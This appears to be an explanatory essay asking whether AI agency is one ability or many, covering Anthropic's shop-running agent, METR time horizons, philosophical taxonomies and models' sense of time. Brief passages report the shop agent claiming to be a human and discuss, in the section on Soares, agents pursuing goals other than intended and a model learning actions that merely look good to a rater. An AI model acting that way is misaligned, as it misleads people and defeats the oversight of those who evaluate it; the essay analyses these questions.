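# Is Agency One Ability or Many, and How Fast Could the Parts Be Combined?

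## The question and the background it needs

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. A program that takes over a software project for an afternoon, or a shop for a month, is an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and AI forecasters closely track the length of the jobs these agents can finish without help. Some forecasters regard agency as one general skill, while others regard it as a bundle of separate abilities, such as keeping track of time, holding on to a goal and replanning when a plan fails. They also disagree about how soon one system will have everything agency requires.

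A small shop run by an AI model illustrates the first disagreement. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The store had a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent searched the web for products, emailed restocking requests, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging platform Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and keep its balance above zero, but it lost money.

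Few of the individual steps were hard. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the United States for $15. Most chatbots of the time could probably have worked out that this was a good deal. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions, and did not pursue the sale. To profit from the offer, it had to order the drinks, have them delivered and sell them to the customer some days later, which takes a sense of time and some way of keeping track of unfinished tasks.

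Other failures point to other abilities. The agent sold metal cubes below cost because customers were keen on them, although its goal was profit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. It announced that it would abolish discount codes, then offered them again within days. For two days around the end of March, it claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. The month's record supports two readings. One is that the agent lacked several separate abilities: keeping to a goal, replanning, remembering, and maintaining a stable identity. The other, which Anthropic suspected, is that several of the failures had one cause, which was that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too ready to give customers what they asked for.

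### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and predicts how the text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first adjust the weights using a very large body of text, then train the model further to follow instructions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. On each call, the model can draw only on what training left in the weights and on the text it is given. The context window limits the length of that text. The model does not run between calls, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless another program supplies it.

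That other program is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. It is ordinary software that turns a text predictor into something that acts. The scaffold first assembles a text from the instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of events so far. The model continues this text, and the continuation may contain a request in a fixed format, such as a web search for Dutch chocolate milk or a new price for citrus fruit. The scaffold carries out the request (the action), adds the result (the observation) to the record and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or tokens.

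A month of shopkeeping produces far more text than the context window holds, so Anthropic gave the agent tools for writing notes and reading them back, for example on the shop's balance and expected cash flow. Here three properties are easy to confuse, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, separate them:

- Long context belongs to the model: how many tokens it can take into account in one pass.
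- A long horizon belongs to the task: how many decisions or actions in sequence it requires.
- Long-term memory belongs to the system: whether information from one step or session remains available at a later one.

Each can vary independently of the others. A scaffold that repeatedly summarises earlier work can let a model with a short context window complete a long task, though the summaries may omit a detail that matters later. A model with a very large window has no long-term memory if nothing carries over between sessions.

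Chen and colleagues use "agent" to mean only the model and its prompts, and treat the scaffold as something around it. In wider use "agent" means the two together, which fits the shop better, since customers dealt with the combination. The boundary still matters. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, and it lists as unsolved how much of the ability to do long tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it. If a notes file can make up for poor memory, then an afternoon of programming may give the agent a memory that the model still lacks.

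Developers can also change the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the kinds of output that led to high scores more likely. For an agent, an attempt can be a whole run of the loop, in which it reads the files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again. The score depends only on the outcome, so nobody has to specify which abilities the run requires. The method works best where a program can check success, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Shopkeeping falls in between, because profit is easy to count but arrives weeks after the decisions that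 produced it. Anthropic named reinforcement learning on business decisions as a possible longer-term way to improve its shopkeeper.

### The time horizon

The usual yardstick for agents comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Some tasks have only an expert's estimate or a time from quality testing. It then joins the model to a scaffold, launches six independent runs per task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified notation the curve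 is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the point where (t/h)^β equals one quarter, which gives t = h / 4^(1/β). With β = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two. Since both figures come off one curve with two parameters, the second is not a fully independent measurement, as one of the measure's main authors concedes in a note on its limits for METR (2026).

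A time horizon of eight hours describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR looked at a GPT-5 agent on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, close to that agent's horizon, the agent always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes humans is evidently only part of what makes it hard for a machine.

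METR wants long tasks to have parts that depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Requiring dependent parts brings the measure close to the agency the shop required, but the tasks differ greatly from running the shop in other ways. Those in the suite behind METR's published horizons are self-contained and well specified, and a program scores them. The human benchmark is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee with years of background. In January 2026 METR acknowledged that the suite had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a human. Its results therefore don't show what a three-year horizon would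 mean for a job under a manager, and an agent could score very well on it and still give away the shop's stock to anyone who asked.

Results also depend heavily on the field. The same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. Even within software, the scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Moving from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The critic Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measure describes performance on benchmarks and badly overstates what agents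 manage in real research work. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so the dispute is largely about how much worse. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work, including a task in which models design new evaluations for METR's staff to judge.

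The time horizon gives one number for the whole agent, which is its main limitation for studying what agency consists of. An agent that fails a ten-hour task gets the same score whether it forgot an earlier decision, lost sight of the goal or stuck to a hopeless plan. A rising horizon is equally consistent with a single skill that grows, a set of abilities that improve together, and a series of bottlenecks that developers clear one after another.

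### Two claims and their four combinations

The composition claim holds that agency is a set of separable abilities and not a single skill. For the claim to be true in a useful sense, an agent must be able to have one of the abilities and lack another, and developers must be able to improve one while the rest stay roughly as they were. Listing the things a good shopkeeper does is not enough to show this, since anyone can write such a list and the published ones differ a good deal.

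The speed claim is about how long it takes to get all the component abilities working together in one system. Estimates range from a few years to several decades.

The number of abilities that make up agency does not determine how quickly AI systems could acquire it, though people often assume that many parts mean a long wait. Different teams can work on different parts at once, a scaffold can supply some of them with little effort, and training on whole tasks may produce several together without anyone aiming at them. If agency were instead one skill that models learn only from long tasks, progress could be very slow, because each training attempt might take weeks to run and produce only one score. Agency could therefore be one ability or many, and quick or slow to develop in either case, and these four combinations lead to different expectations.

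| | Soon | Late |
|---|---|---|
| **One skill** | Agents improve on long tasks of all kinds more or less together, and reach month-long jobs within a few years. | Agents improve just as evenly, but so slowly that month-long jobs stay out of reach for decades. |
| **Many abilities** | Agents fail whole classes of jobs for want of one or two abilities, then pass many of them within a short time once developers supply what was missing. | Agents do well on tests of each ability for years, while whole jobs keep failing because a part is missing or the parts do not work together. |

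The two entries on the right are hard to tell apart without a close look, because in both the agents keep failing at long jobs. The two on the left are also hard to tell apart once the agents complete those jobs. The entries differ in whether performance changes evenly across tasks or in jumps along the way, and in whether abilities rise together or separately.

### Why the answer matters for forecasting

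Suppose an agent can find suppliers, set sensible prices, stick to its goal and change its plans, but loses track of what it has promised customers. It might look competent in any given hour and still fail every month. A forecaster who counts completed months would score it at zero, the same as an agent that can do none of these things. If someone gives it a reliable record of its promises, it may immediately start completing months, and the forecaster will see a sudden leap from one modest repair. If the composition claim is right, a nearly complete system may look far from complete until the last part is added.

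The shop's later history partly fits this pattern. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, in which the company gave the agent a system of customer records, a view of what it had paid for each item, a tool for setting reminders, and a procedure that made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, though the agents still needed a lot of human support, some of it to get them out of trouble with customers. Anthropic counted the forced procedures among the most effective changes and likened them to institutional memory. But the company also replaced the model with newer ones, and customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. The composition question therefore arises here too, because we can't tell how much of the recovery came from supplying missing parts and how much from a generally better model.

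An agent with four of the five abilities it needs is not necessarily four fifths of the way to agency, since the fifth may be the hardest or may not have been identified. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. These figures show that a strong result on one part of a job is a poor guide to whether an agent could take over the whole job. They do not establish the composition claim, because they measure success at kinds of task and not component abilities.

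The dates in published forecasts can depend heavily on this kind of judgment. METR points to the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which one parameter sets how far growth in time horizons departs from a steady exponential. Changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it. A forecaster has reason to expect growth to steepen if agents seem to lack only one or two parts that are within reach, and reason to doubt it if the missing parts seem numerous or hard.

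## Is agency one ability or many?

To count the missing parts of agency, a forecaster needs a list of the parts, and philosophers and AI researchers have published many. The seven lists compared here have four to seven entries each. They overlap a good deal, but none has a separate entry for a sense of time or a stable identity.

### How researchers divide agency

The longest of the seven is the work of a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe an agent by how far it has each of these capacities:

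- Representation: detecting and keeping track of the surroundings, the system's own state and the actions open to it.
- Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and spending internal resources such as energy or thought on them.
- Expectation: combining representation and goals to estimate how valuable each available action would be.
- Decision-making: choosing an action and starting it, on the basis of those estimates or some other criterion.
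- Planning and self-monitoring: working out a sequence of actions over time and carrying it out.
- Learning: noticing that a result differs from what the system expected, and revising the expectation.
- Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

Each capacity comes in degrees, so Chai and Railton give a system a profile rather than a place on a single scale. A sponge larva has a profile of mostly low levels. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a spot on a reef to settle. More sophisticated agents also have, among other things, episodic memory (memory of particular past events), self-reflection and an understanding of other minds. Chai and Railton call the seven capacities a connected "functional kind", meaning that a system with all of them can coordinate them, for example to pursue a goal over time as circumstances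 change.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven computer science definitions of an agent, published between 1995 and 2024, and draws four dimensions from what they have in common. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the capacity to perceive and affect an environment, and the same degree of control gets a higher level in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the dimensions for regulators, who need to know how much a system could do and how closely to watch it, so the dimensions describe systems largely from the outside.

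A simpler division separates four roles in any purposeful act. Someone who makes tea has a goal (the tea), situational awareness (knowing where the kettle is), planning capacity (deciding to go downstairs and switch it on) and implementation capacity (hands and legs).

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) lists six traits of the kind of agency that could make an artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a human's) dangerous: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing plans by their outcomes), scale (sensitivity to effects far away or far in the future), coherence (being unified behind a single plan) and flexibility (adapting the plan as circumstances change). The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), proposes a profile of agency with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding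 world, long-term planning and acting for reasons.

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents, memory, planning and learning, and sorts the recurring limitations of current systems into five groups: persistent state modelling (keeping and revising an internal picture of the situation), goal-directed autonomy, self-monitoring and control, interaction with the environment, and learning and adaptation. The grouping is an interpretation of the literature, and the paper does not test whether the five vary separately. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) names perception, intent, constraint, feedback and "affective-conative inference", which means weighing what matters at this moment and why.

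The table shows where each list places the four abilities that long unsupervised work seems to require. If a list has no matching entry, the table gives the nearest one.

| Division | Sense of time | Stable identity | Persistent goals | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Railton | Part of planning | Part of representation (the system's own state) | Goal-directedness | Planning and self-monitoring, with learning |
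| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | No entry | No entry | Part of goal complexity | Part of goal complexity |
| Four roles | Part of situational awareness | Part of situational awareness | Goals | Planning capacity |
| Ngo | Part of scale | Part of self-awareness | Coherence | Flexibility |
| Dung | Part of long-term planning | No entry | Goal-directedness | Part of long-term planning |
| Ferreira | No entry | Part of perception (the agent's own condition) | Intent | Feedback |
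| Akinrele and colleagues | No entry | Part of persistent state modelling | Goal-directed autonomy | Part of goal-directed autonomy |

Every list includes goals, and nearly all include planning, either as its own entry or as part of another. Most also include some contact with the surroundings, through perception, action or both. Learning from results is less common. It has an entry only in the lists by Chai and Railton, Akinrele and colleagues, and Ferreira, who calls it feedback. Only Ngo gives replanning its own entry.

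Time and identity probably lack entries because most of the works cover agents in general, including animals and people. A sponge larva lives continuously in one body, so it never has to work out how long it was switched off or whether a set of notes is its own. A language-model agent depends on its scaffold for the date and a record of what it did before. The list of what a language-model agent lacks may therefore be longer than any general list of the parts of agency, and a forecaster who takes a list from philosophy could miss two of the parts that matter.

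### Parts that can be told apart and parts that can exist apart

The composition claim holds only if the abilities that make up agency can be separated, not just told apart. A mechanic can remove a car's engine or its radio and leave the other in place. The front and back of a sheet of paper are easy to tell apart, but nobody can remove one and leave the other.

By definition, three of Chai and Railton's seven capacities cannot exist alone. Expectation combines representation with goals, so it requires both. Learning revises expectations, so it requires expectation. Autonomy is independence in exercising the other six. The dependence is one-way, since a system can represent its surroundings without expecting anything of them. These dependencies complicate counting abilities from test scores. An agent that perceives badly will also form poor expectations and learn poorly, and its low scores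 on all three could look like the lack of one general skill.

The four roles in making tea are much easier to separate, and people do so all the time. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies the knowledge, the plan and the action, but the goal comes from the patient's earlier wishes. A route planner such as Google Maps can plan a journey, but the user chooses the destination. In most language-model agents, the goal is a few sentences in the prompt, which a user can replace without changing the model, the tools or the notes file.

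Separating the roles has a drawback, however. Whoever makes the plan needs to know the situation and the goal, and passing that knowledge along takes effort and loses detail. Capable agents also make plans to find things out, such as phoning a supplier before promising a delivery date. To make such a plan, an agent has to consider its goal, what it already knows and what it can do together. Parts that developed together are therefore likely to work better than parts from different sources, though nobody has measured how much better in general.

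Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems on their dimensions of agency, and the resulting profiles offer some evidence on whether those dimensions vary separately. The systems were AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
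| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The four systems come in different orders in different columns, whereas the order should be the same in every column if agency were one ability. Waymo's car is more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less general, and AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but lower on everything else. These scores are the authors' judgments, not measurements, and they compare machines of very different designs, such as a Go program and a chatbot, which can differ in many ways that two chatbots would not.

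From ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only two systems of similar design, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity each rise by one level, while generality stays the same. That looks more like abilities moving together, although the comparison combines the effects of a better model and added tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile once developers give it new tools or a new setting. Efficacy depends partly on an agent's surroundings, so it can increase without the agent learning anything.

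### Whether the parts add up

Ferreira, who works at the company Wyrde AI, regards agency as "an organizational property" that depends on how a system's parts work together. He argues that a system could have a model, memory, tools, planning and goals and still not behave like an agent, if its memory stores facts without tracking when they matter or its planner produces steps without accounting for their significance.

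Ferreira's example is a personal assistant that monitors its user's work, messages and health through the day. Within a short time it picks up a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The work warning should come first, the health alert can wait for a pause, and the messages can be summarized later. If the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first. An assistant that interrupts three times, or leads with the wrong item, has failed to judge what deserves attention now, even though it perceived everything correctly and may reason and use tools well. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. The assistant must decide whether, when and how to act, and its options include waiting, asking and staying silent.

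Ferreira's alternative is also a list, and he holds that a system entirely lacking any of its five elements is not an agent, however capable it is otherwise. His objection can be read in two ways. Judging what matters now may be an ability that developers can test and train, in which case it is another component, which the usual lists leave out. Or it may arise only from the way the other parts interact, in which case a system could pass a test for every item on a list and still fail as a whole. Ferreira's paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't settle which reading is right. The shop agent's failure to follow up the Irn-Bru offer fits either one.

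### The argument for a single ability

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that two of the supposed parts of agency, persistent goals and replanning, come with success at long tasks. At the time, AI systems were poor at large engineering projects and at writing books with a long arc of foreshadowing, and they showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares holds that these two facts are more or less the same.

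He says a system "wants" an outcome, in a behavioural sense, if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He makes no claim about what, if anything, the system feels. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

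Suppose a company gives an agent six months to open a second shop. The landlord withdraws, a supplier goes bankrupt, and the council asks for a permit that nobody had mentioned. No plan made on the first day could have covered all this. The agent has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and keep pursuing the same goal. If it switched to a new goal at every setback, it would open the shop only by luck. An agent that reliably finishes such projects therefore already holds on to its goal and replans. Soares finds this point almost tautological. He also treats this behaviour as a matter of degree, since a chess program that wins however its opponent plays shows a little of it within the game.

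Soares adds, with less support, that the goal a system keeps pursuing need not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admired them, and later invented birth control. If he is right, long tasks require an agent to pursue some goal steadily but don't determine which goal.

A critical review below the post calls the connection a duality. People who worry about AI are relieved that language models do not try hard to reach distant goals by themselves, while investors are disappointed by it. Work that satisfies the investors therefore also removes the relief. The reviewer accepts this point but considers it obvious, and faults the post for being unclear about what it argues against.

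Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that an agent needs both persistence and replanning to finish long tasks in a changeable world, not that agency is one ability. A driver needs both steering and braking to get home, but an instructor can teach and test them separately. An agent may also fail at either one alone. It may find clever ways around every obstacle but drift towards an easier goal, or keep its goal but repeat a plan that cannot work. If both kinds of failure are common, developers have two problems to solve.

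In the discussion under the post, Soares's critics mostly disputed the link between long tasks and wanting. Their main reply is that planning and goals can be in different parts of a system. For example, a model might be good at identifying which action would best achieve X. A simple program could prompt it for that action at every step, with an up-to-date description of the situation. Together, the program and model would work around obstacles towards X, but the model itself would help just as readily with Y if someone changed the prompt.

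Defenders answered that the world is too complicated for anyone to write out a plan in advance, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. Even in chess, no adviser could list all its moves before the game, because the right move depends on the opponent's unpredictable replies. The critics agreed, but saw no reason why asking for advice many times should require a different kind of adviser from asking once. One critic imagined training a model for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work. The model might learn to take actions that look good to the rater, while only the rater had the six-month goal.

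Another objection concerns the definition of wanting. If a system wants something whenever it suggests sensible ways around obstacles, then prompted language models already wanted things in 2023, and the argument proves very little. The argument also hasn't shown that long tasks require wanting in the stronger sense of having preferences that stay the same whatever the prompt says. Some of Soares's defenders accepted the weaker definition and thought of wanting as a spectrum, with scaffolds and training moving a system further along it.

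Who is right in this exchange depends on where an agent's persistence comes from, which also matters for the composition claim. Agents have become much better at long tasks since 2023, and their goals still usually come from text in a prompt, which favours the critics. But the critics' case is strongest when a scaffold that people wrote and understand returns the agent to its goal. One critic conceded that the picture would change if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning. A model rewarded only at the end of a long run has to learn for itself to return to the goal after a setback. Persistence and replanning may then develop together in the weights, even though a programmer could have supplied them separately.

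### What human development suggests

People are the clearest example of agents that have all the abilities in question, and they acquire them over time. The mathematician David Mumford, who also worked on computer vision, uses this development as a guide to AI in *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026). He argues that human agency takes about 20 years to develop, with spurts around the age of five and in adolescence.

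At four or five, children begin to understand that other people have their own beliefs and wishes, and to form memories of particular past events. They also start to look forward to things and imagine them. Mumford regards a child of this age as a full agent whose plans are still rudimentary. A five-year-old cannot yet build a plan out of smaller plans or prepare alternatives for different results along the way. Those skills mature in adolescence.

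Mumford connects this timetable with the growth of myelin, the insulating sheath that nerve fibres need to carry signals properly over long distances in the brain. Myelin forms rapidly in the first five years and again in adolescence. Much of it covers the long tracts between the sensory areas at the back of the brain and the frontal lobes, whose foremost part deals with planning. He thinks the planning regions exist early but need years to become properly connected to the rest of the brain.

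The paper's evidence is weak for such a broad claim. Mumford relies on a web page for parents for the stages of play, and he quotes a ChatGPT answer on the development of a sense of self. The myelin curve comes from an article in *Nature Neuroscience*, but a match in timing between two curves does not show that one causes the other. He gives no sample sizes or measure of how closely agency follows myelin in individual children.

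Taken at face value, the timetable of child development supports both sides. Children begin to remember events, imagine the future and understand other minds at about the same age, as they might if a single change caused all three. Complex planning develops about ten years later, so children can have goals, memories and expectations for years without it, which shows that some components of agency can exist without others.

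Mumford also proposes a design for AI agents, which he names after Shesha, a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. The body is one large language model, which corresponds to the back of the brain. Each head is a separate agent that works in its own setting, such as an office, and chooses actions as the frontal lobes do. Connections modelled on the brain's long tracts link the heads to the body. Each head would begin as an apprentice, learning its co-workers' jobs and personalities and remembering its own mistakes.

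Mumford doubts that deep learning, the method behind language models, is suited to choosing sequences of actions. For the heads he suggests something like the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. One network compresses each observation into a short description that keeps only what matters for movement. A second network predicts how an action will change that description, and the system searches for the most efficient series of actions that leads from the present description to the desired one. LeCun's team has applied the design to simple robot movements, but Mumford is unsure whether it would carry over to social situations. He expects training data to be the biggest obstacle, because a system can't practice office work endlessly against itself as it can a game.

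Nobody has built the Shesha design. Mumford's doubt about deep learning also fits poorly with results in software, where agents based on language models now complete tasks that take skilled people many hours and require long sequences of choices that depend on earlier ones. The doubt is more convincing for work with colleagues, which standard agent tests hardly cover.

### What brain injuries and test scores suggest

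Brain injuries can impair one ability while sparing others that normally go with it. In *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (1991), the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess examined three patients with head injuries that involved the front of the brain. All three had badly disorganised everyday lives, even though they did well on tests of intelligence, language and perception. Two of them also did well on a range of standard tests for frontal-lobe damage.

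Shallice and Burgess gave the three patients two new tests, each made up of several easy jobs, with nobody to tell them when to switch. In one test, they had 15 minutes to divide among six simple paper tasks. In the other, they ran errands in a shopping street, which included buying a few items, finding out some facts and being at a certain place 15 minutes after the start. All three had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on one job. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it to mind later when nothing in front of them served as a reminder.

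This is strong evidence that people can lose the ability to organise several tasks over time while keeping their general intelligence. But it comes from only three patients, and injuries of this kind rarely damage just one brain region. It also does not show the reverse, that someone could organise a complicated day without a fair amount of general intelligence.

Researchers look for separate abilities in healthy people by examining how scores on different tasks correlate. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (2000), Miyake, Friedman and colleagues tested 137 students on nine tasks that call for executive functions, the processes by which people control their own thought and action. Three tasks measured switching between activities, three measured updating the contents of working memory, and three measured holding back an automatic response. The estimated correlations between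 the three underlying abilities ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 would mean they were unrelated and 1 would mean they were a single ability. The abilities therefore overlapped substantially but were distinct.

The three abilities also mattered for different complex tasks. Switching predicted success at a card-sorting game with changing rules, while holding back responses predicted success at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. None of the three predicted how well the students did two things at once, so scores on the separate abilities were little help in predicting at least one way of combining tasks.

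Miyake and Friedman later came to prefer a model with one common ability, which influences all nine tasks, and two narrower ones for switching and updating. The common ability accounted for holding back responses, which no longer needed a separate factor. Karr and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of this kind covering 46 samples and 9,756 people, and re-analysed a subset of the data. No model fitted consistently. A single factor did comparatively well in children, as did a common factor with narrower ones in adults, which suggests that the abilities grow more distinct with age. Even in humans, after decades of testing, the number of components researchers find depends on whom they test and which model they fit.

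### How far this applies to language models

Mumford justifies comparing brains and machines with an argument from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that both have to solve the same problems, so one theory of the problem should cover both. The argument is reasonable when applied to what a task demands. A person or program with several errands to run must keep track of the unfinished ones and return to them at the right time. The argument is a much weaker guide to how a machine will meet those demands, or how long developers will need to build one that does.

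Even if people need a long apprenticeship to learn a skill, a machine may not need the same one, and may not have to learn the components in the same order. In the 1960s, many theorists believed that only innate, rule-governed structures could explain how people produce an endless variety of sentences. A forecaster reasoning from human development would have expected fluent machines to need a built-in grammar first. Chai and Railton note that large language models later learned to write fluently from text alone, without built-in structures of this kind, although they learn in a fundamentally different way from children. They also cite AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it improved as they removed human input.

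The 20 years that Mumford's title gives for human development are an especially poor basis for a forecast, because they include the time a body and brain take to grow, and a child gets only one life's worth of experience at normal speed. Developers can run many copies of a model at once and give every later copy what training produced. But extra copies do not shorten the wait for slow feedback, such as a business's results for the year.

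Correlations between human test scores do not carry over directly to AI models. In people, they reflect genes, health and schooling, whereas models' scores on different benchmarks tend to be correlated for reasons such as model size and training data. Two abilities could be closely linked in people and separate in models, or the reverse.

The clinical evidence is most useful as a guide to designing tests. Shallice and Burgess's patients could pass a long series of short tests because the examiner organised the work for them, presenting one problem at a time and saying when to stop. A scaffold that gives a language model one well-defined step at a time also organises the work for it. To find out whether an agent can organise work by itself, a tester has to give it several easy jobs, limited time and no reminders.

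## A sense of time

Suppose the shop agent looks up a delivery at 9:00 a.m., finds that the parcel is on the van, and has instructions to check again after six hours. A human assistant would notice the time passing. A language model does not run between calls, so nothing in it tracks the hours. If the scaffold next calls the model at 3:00 p.m. and doesn't include any information about the time, the model receives the same text it would have received at 9:01 a.m.

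Even this small errand takes several abilities. The agent has to know the current date and time and track how much time has passed since it last looked. It also has to judge how long its own work will take and decide when to wait, check again or stop.

### Why a language model has no clock

Even while a model is running, it has no direct measure of time. It produces tokens one after another, and Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that their number can serve as a rough clock:

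seconds elapsed = tokens produced × seconds per token

The difficulty is the second factor. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service with network delays, and 20 on a consumer graphics card. Nothing in the prompt shows which of these the model is running on. The length of a user's message is also a poor measure of elapsed time, since someone can paste a long document in a second or spend ten minutes typing one line.

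Models connect length with time. Wang and colleagues showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. With no hints, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time. The researchers then added false timestamps that showed the longer answer taking less time, and counted a choice as correct if it matched the timestamps. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, fell to 27%, while QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 99%. A capable model can therefore use timestamps instead of judging by length, if the text includes them.

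### Knowing the present date

Training data stops some time before a model goes into use, so a model without information about the current date tends to place the present too early. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran into this when he tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its November 2025 release, as covered in Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). According to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. It denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery until it got access to current information.

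A scaffold can prevent such scenes by writing the date into the prompt, but this may not fully correct the model's sense of the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. They asked for the current year directly, and they also gave the model fragments such as "In 2023 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. The implied current year is the one at which the more probable tense switches from past to present or future. In 13 models without instruction training, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

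Naming a different year in the prompt changed the year the model gave when asked directly in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its grammar in only 1.7%. After further training on text with shifted years, the implied year matched the target in only one of eight models. Editing the weights could change either year, but no single edit changed both.

These were open models, far smaller than the ones behind current agents, and completing a sentence is very different from running a shop. Still, an agent that states the date correctly may treat the time of its training as the present when nothing in the task mentions a date. This could affect work that depends on prices, laws or software versions that have changed since training, though it would hardly affect a delivery due this afternoon.

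### Tracking the time between messages

At three o'clock a customer asks whether the parcel has arrived. Without timestamps, the model's context shows a tracking result followed directly by the question, with nothing to indicate that the result is six hours old. The model may well answer that the parcel is still on the van. If the scaffold timestamps every message, the model can work out the result's age with one subtraction. But it still has to do this without being prompted, and then treat a six-hour-old tracking result as out of date while still relying on a supplier's postal address of the same age.

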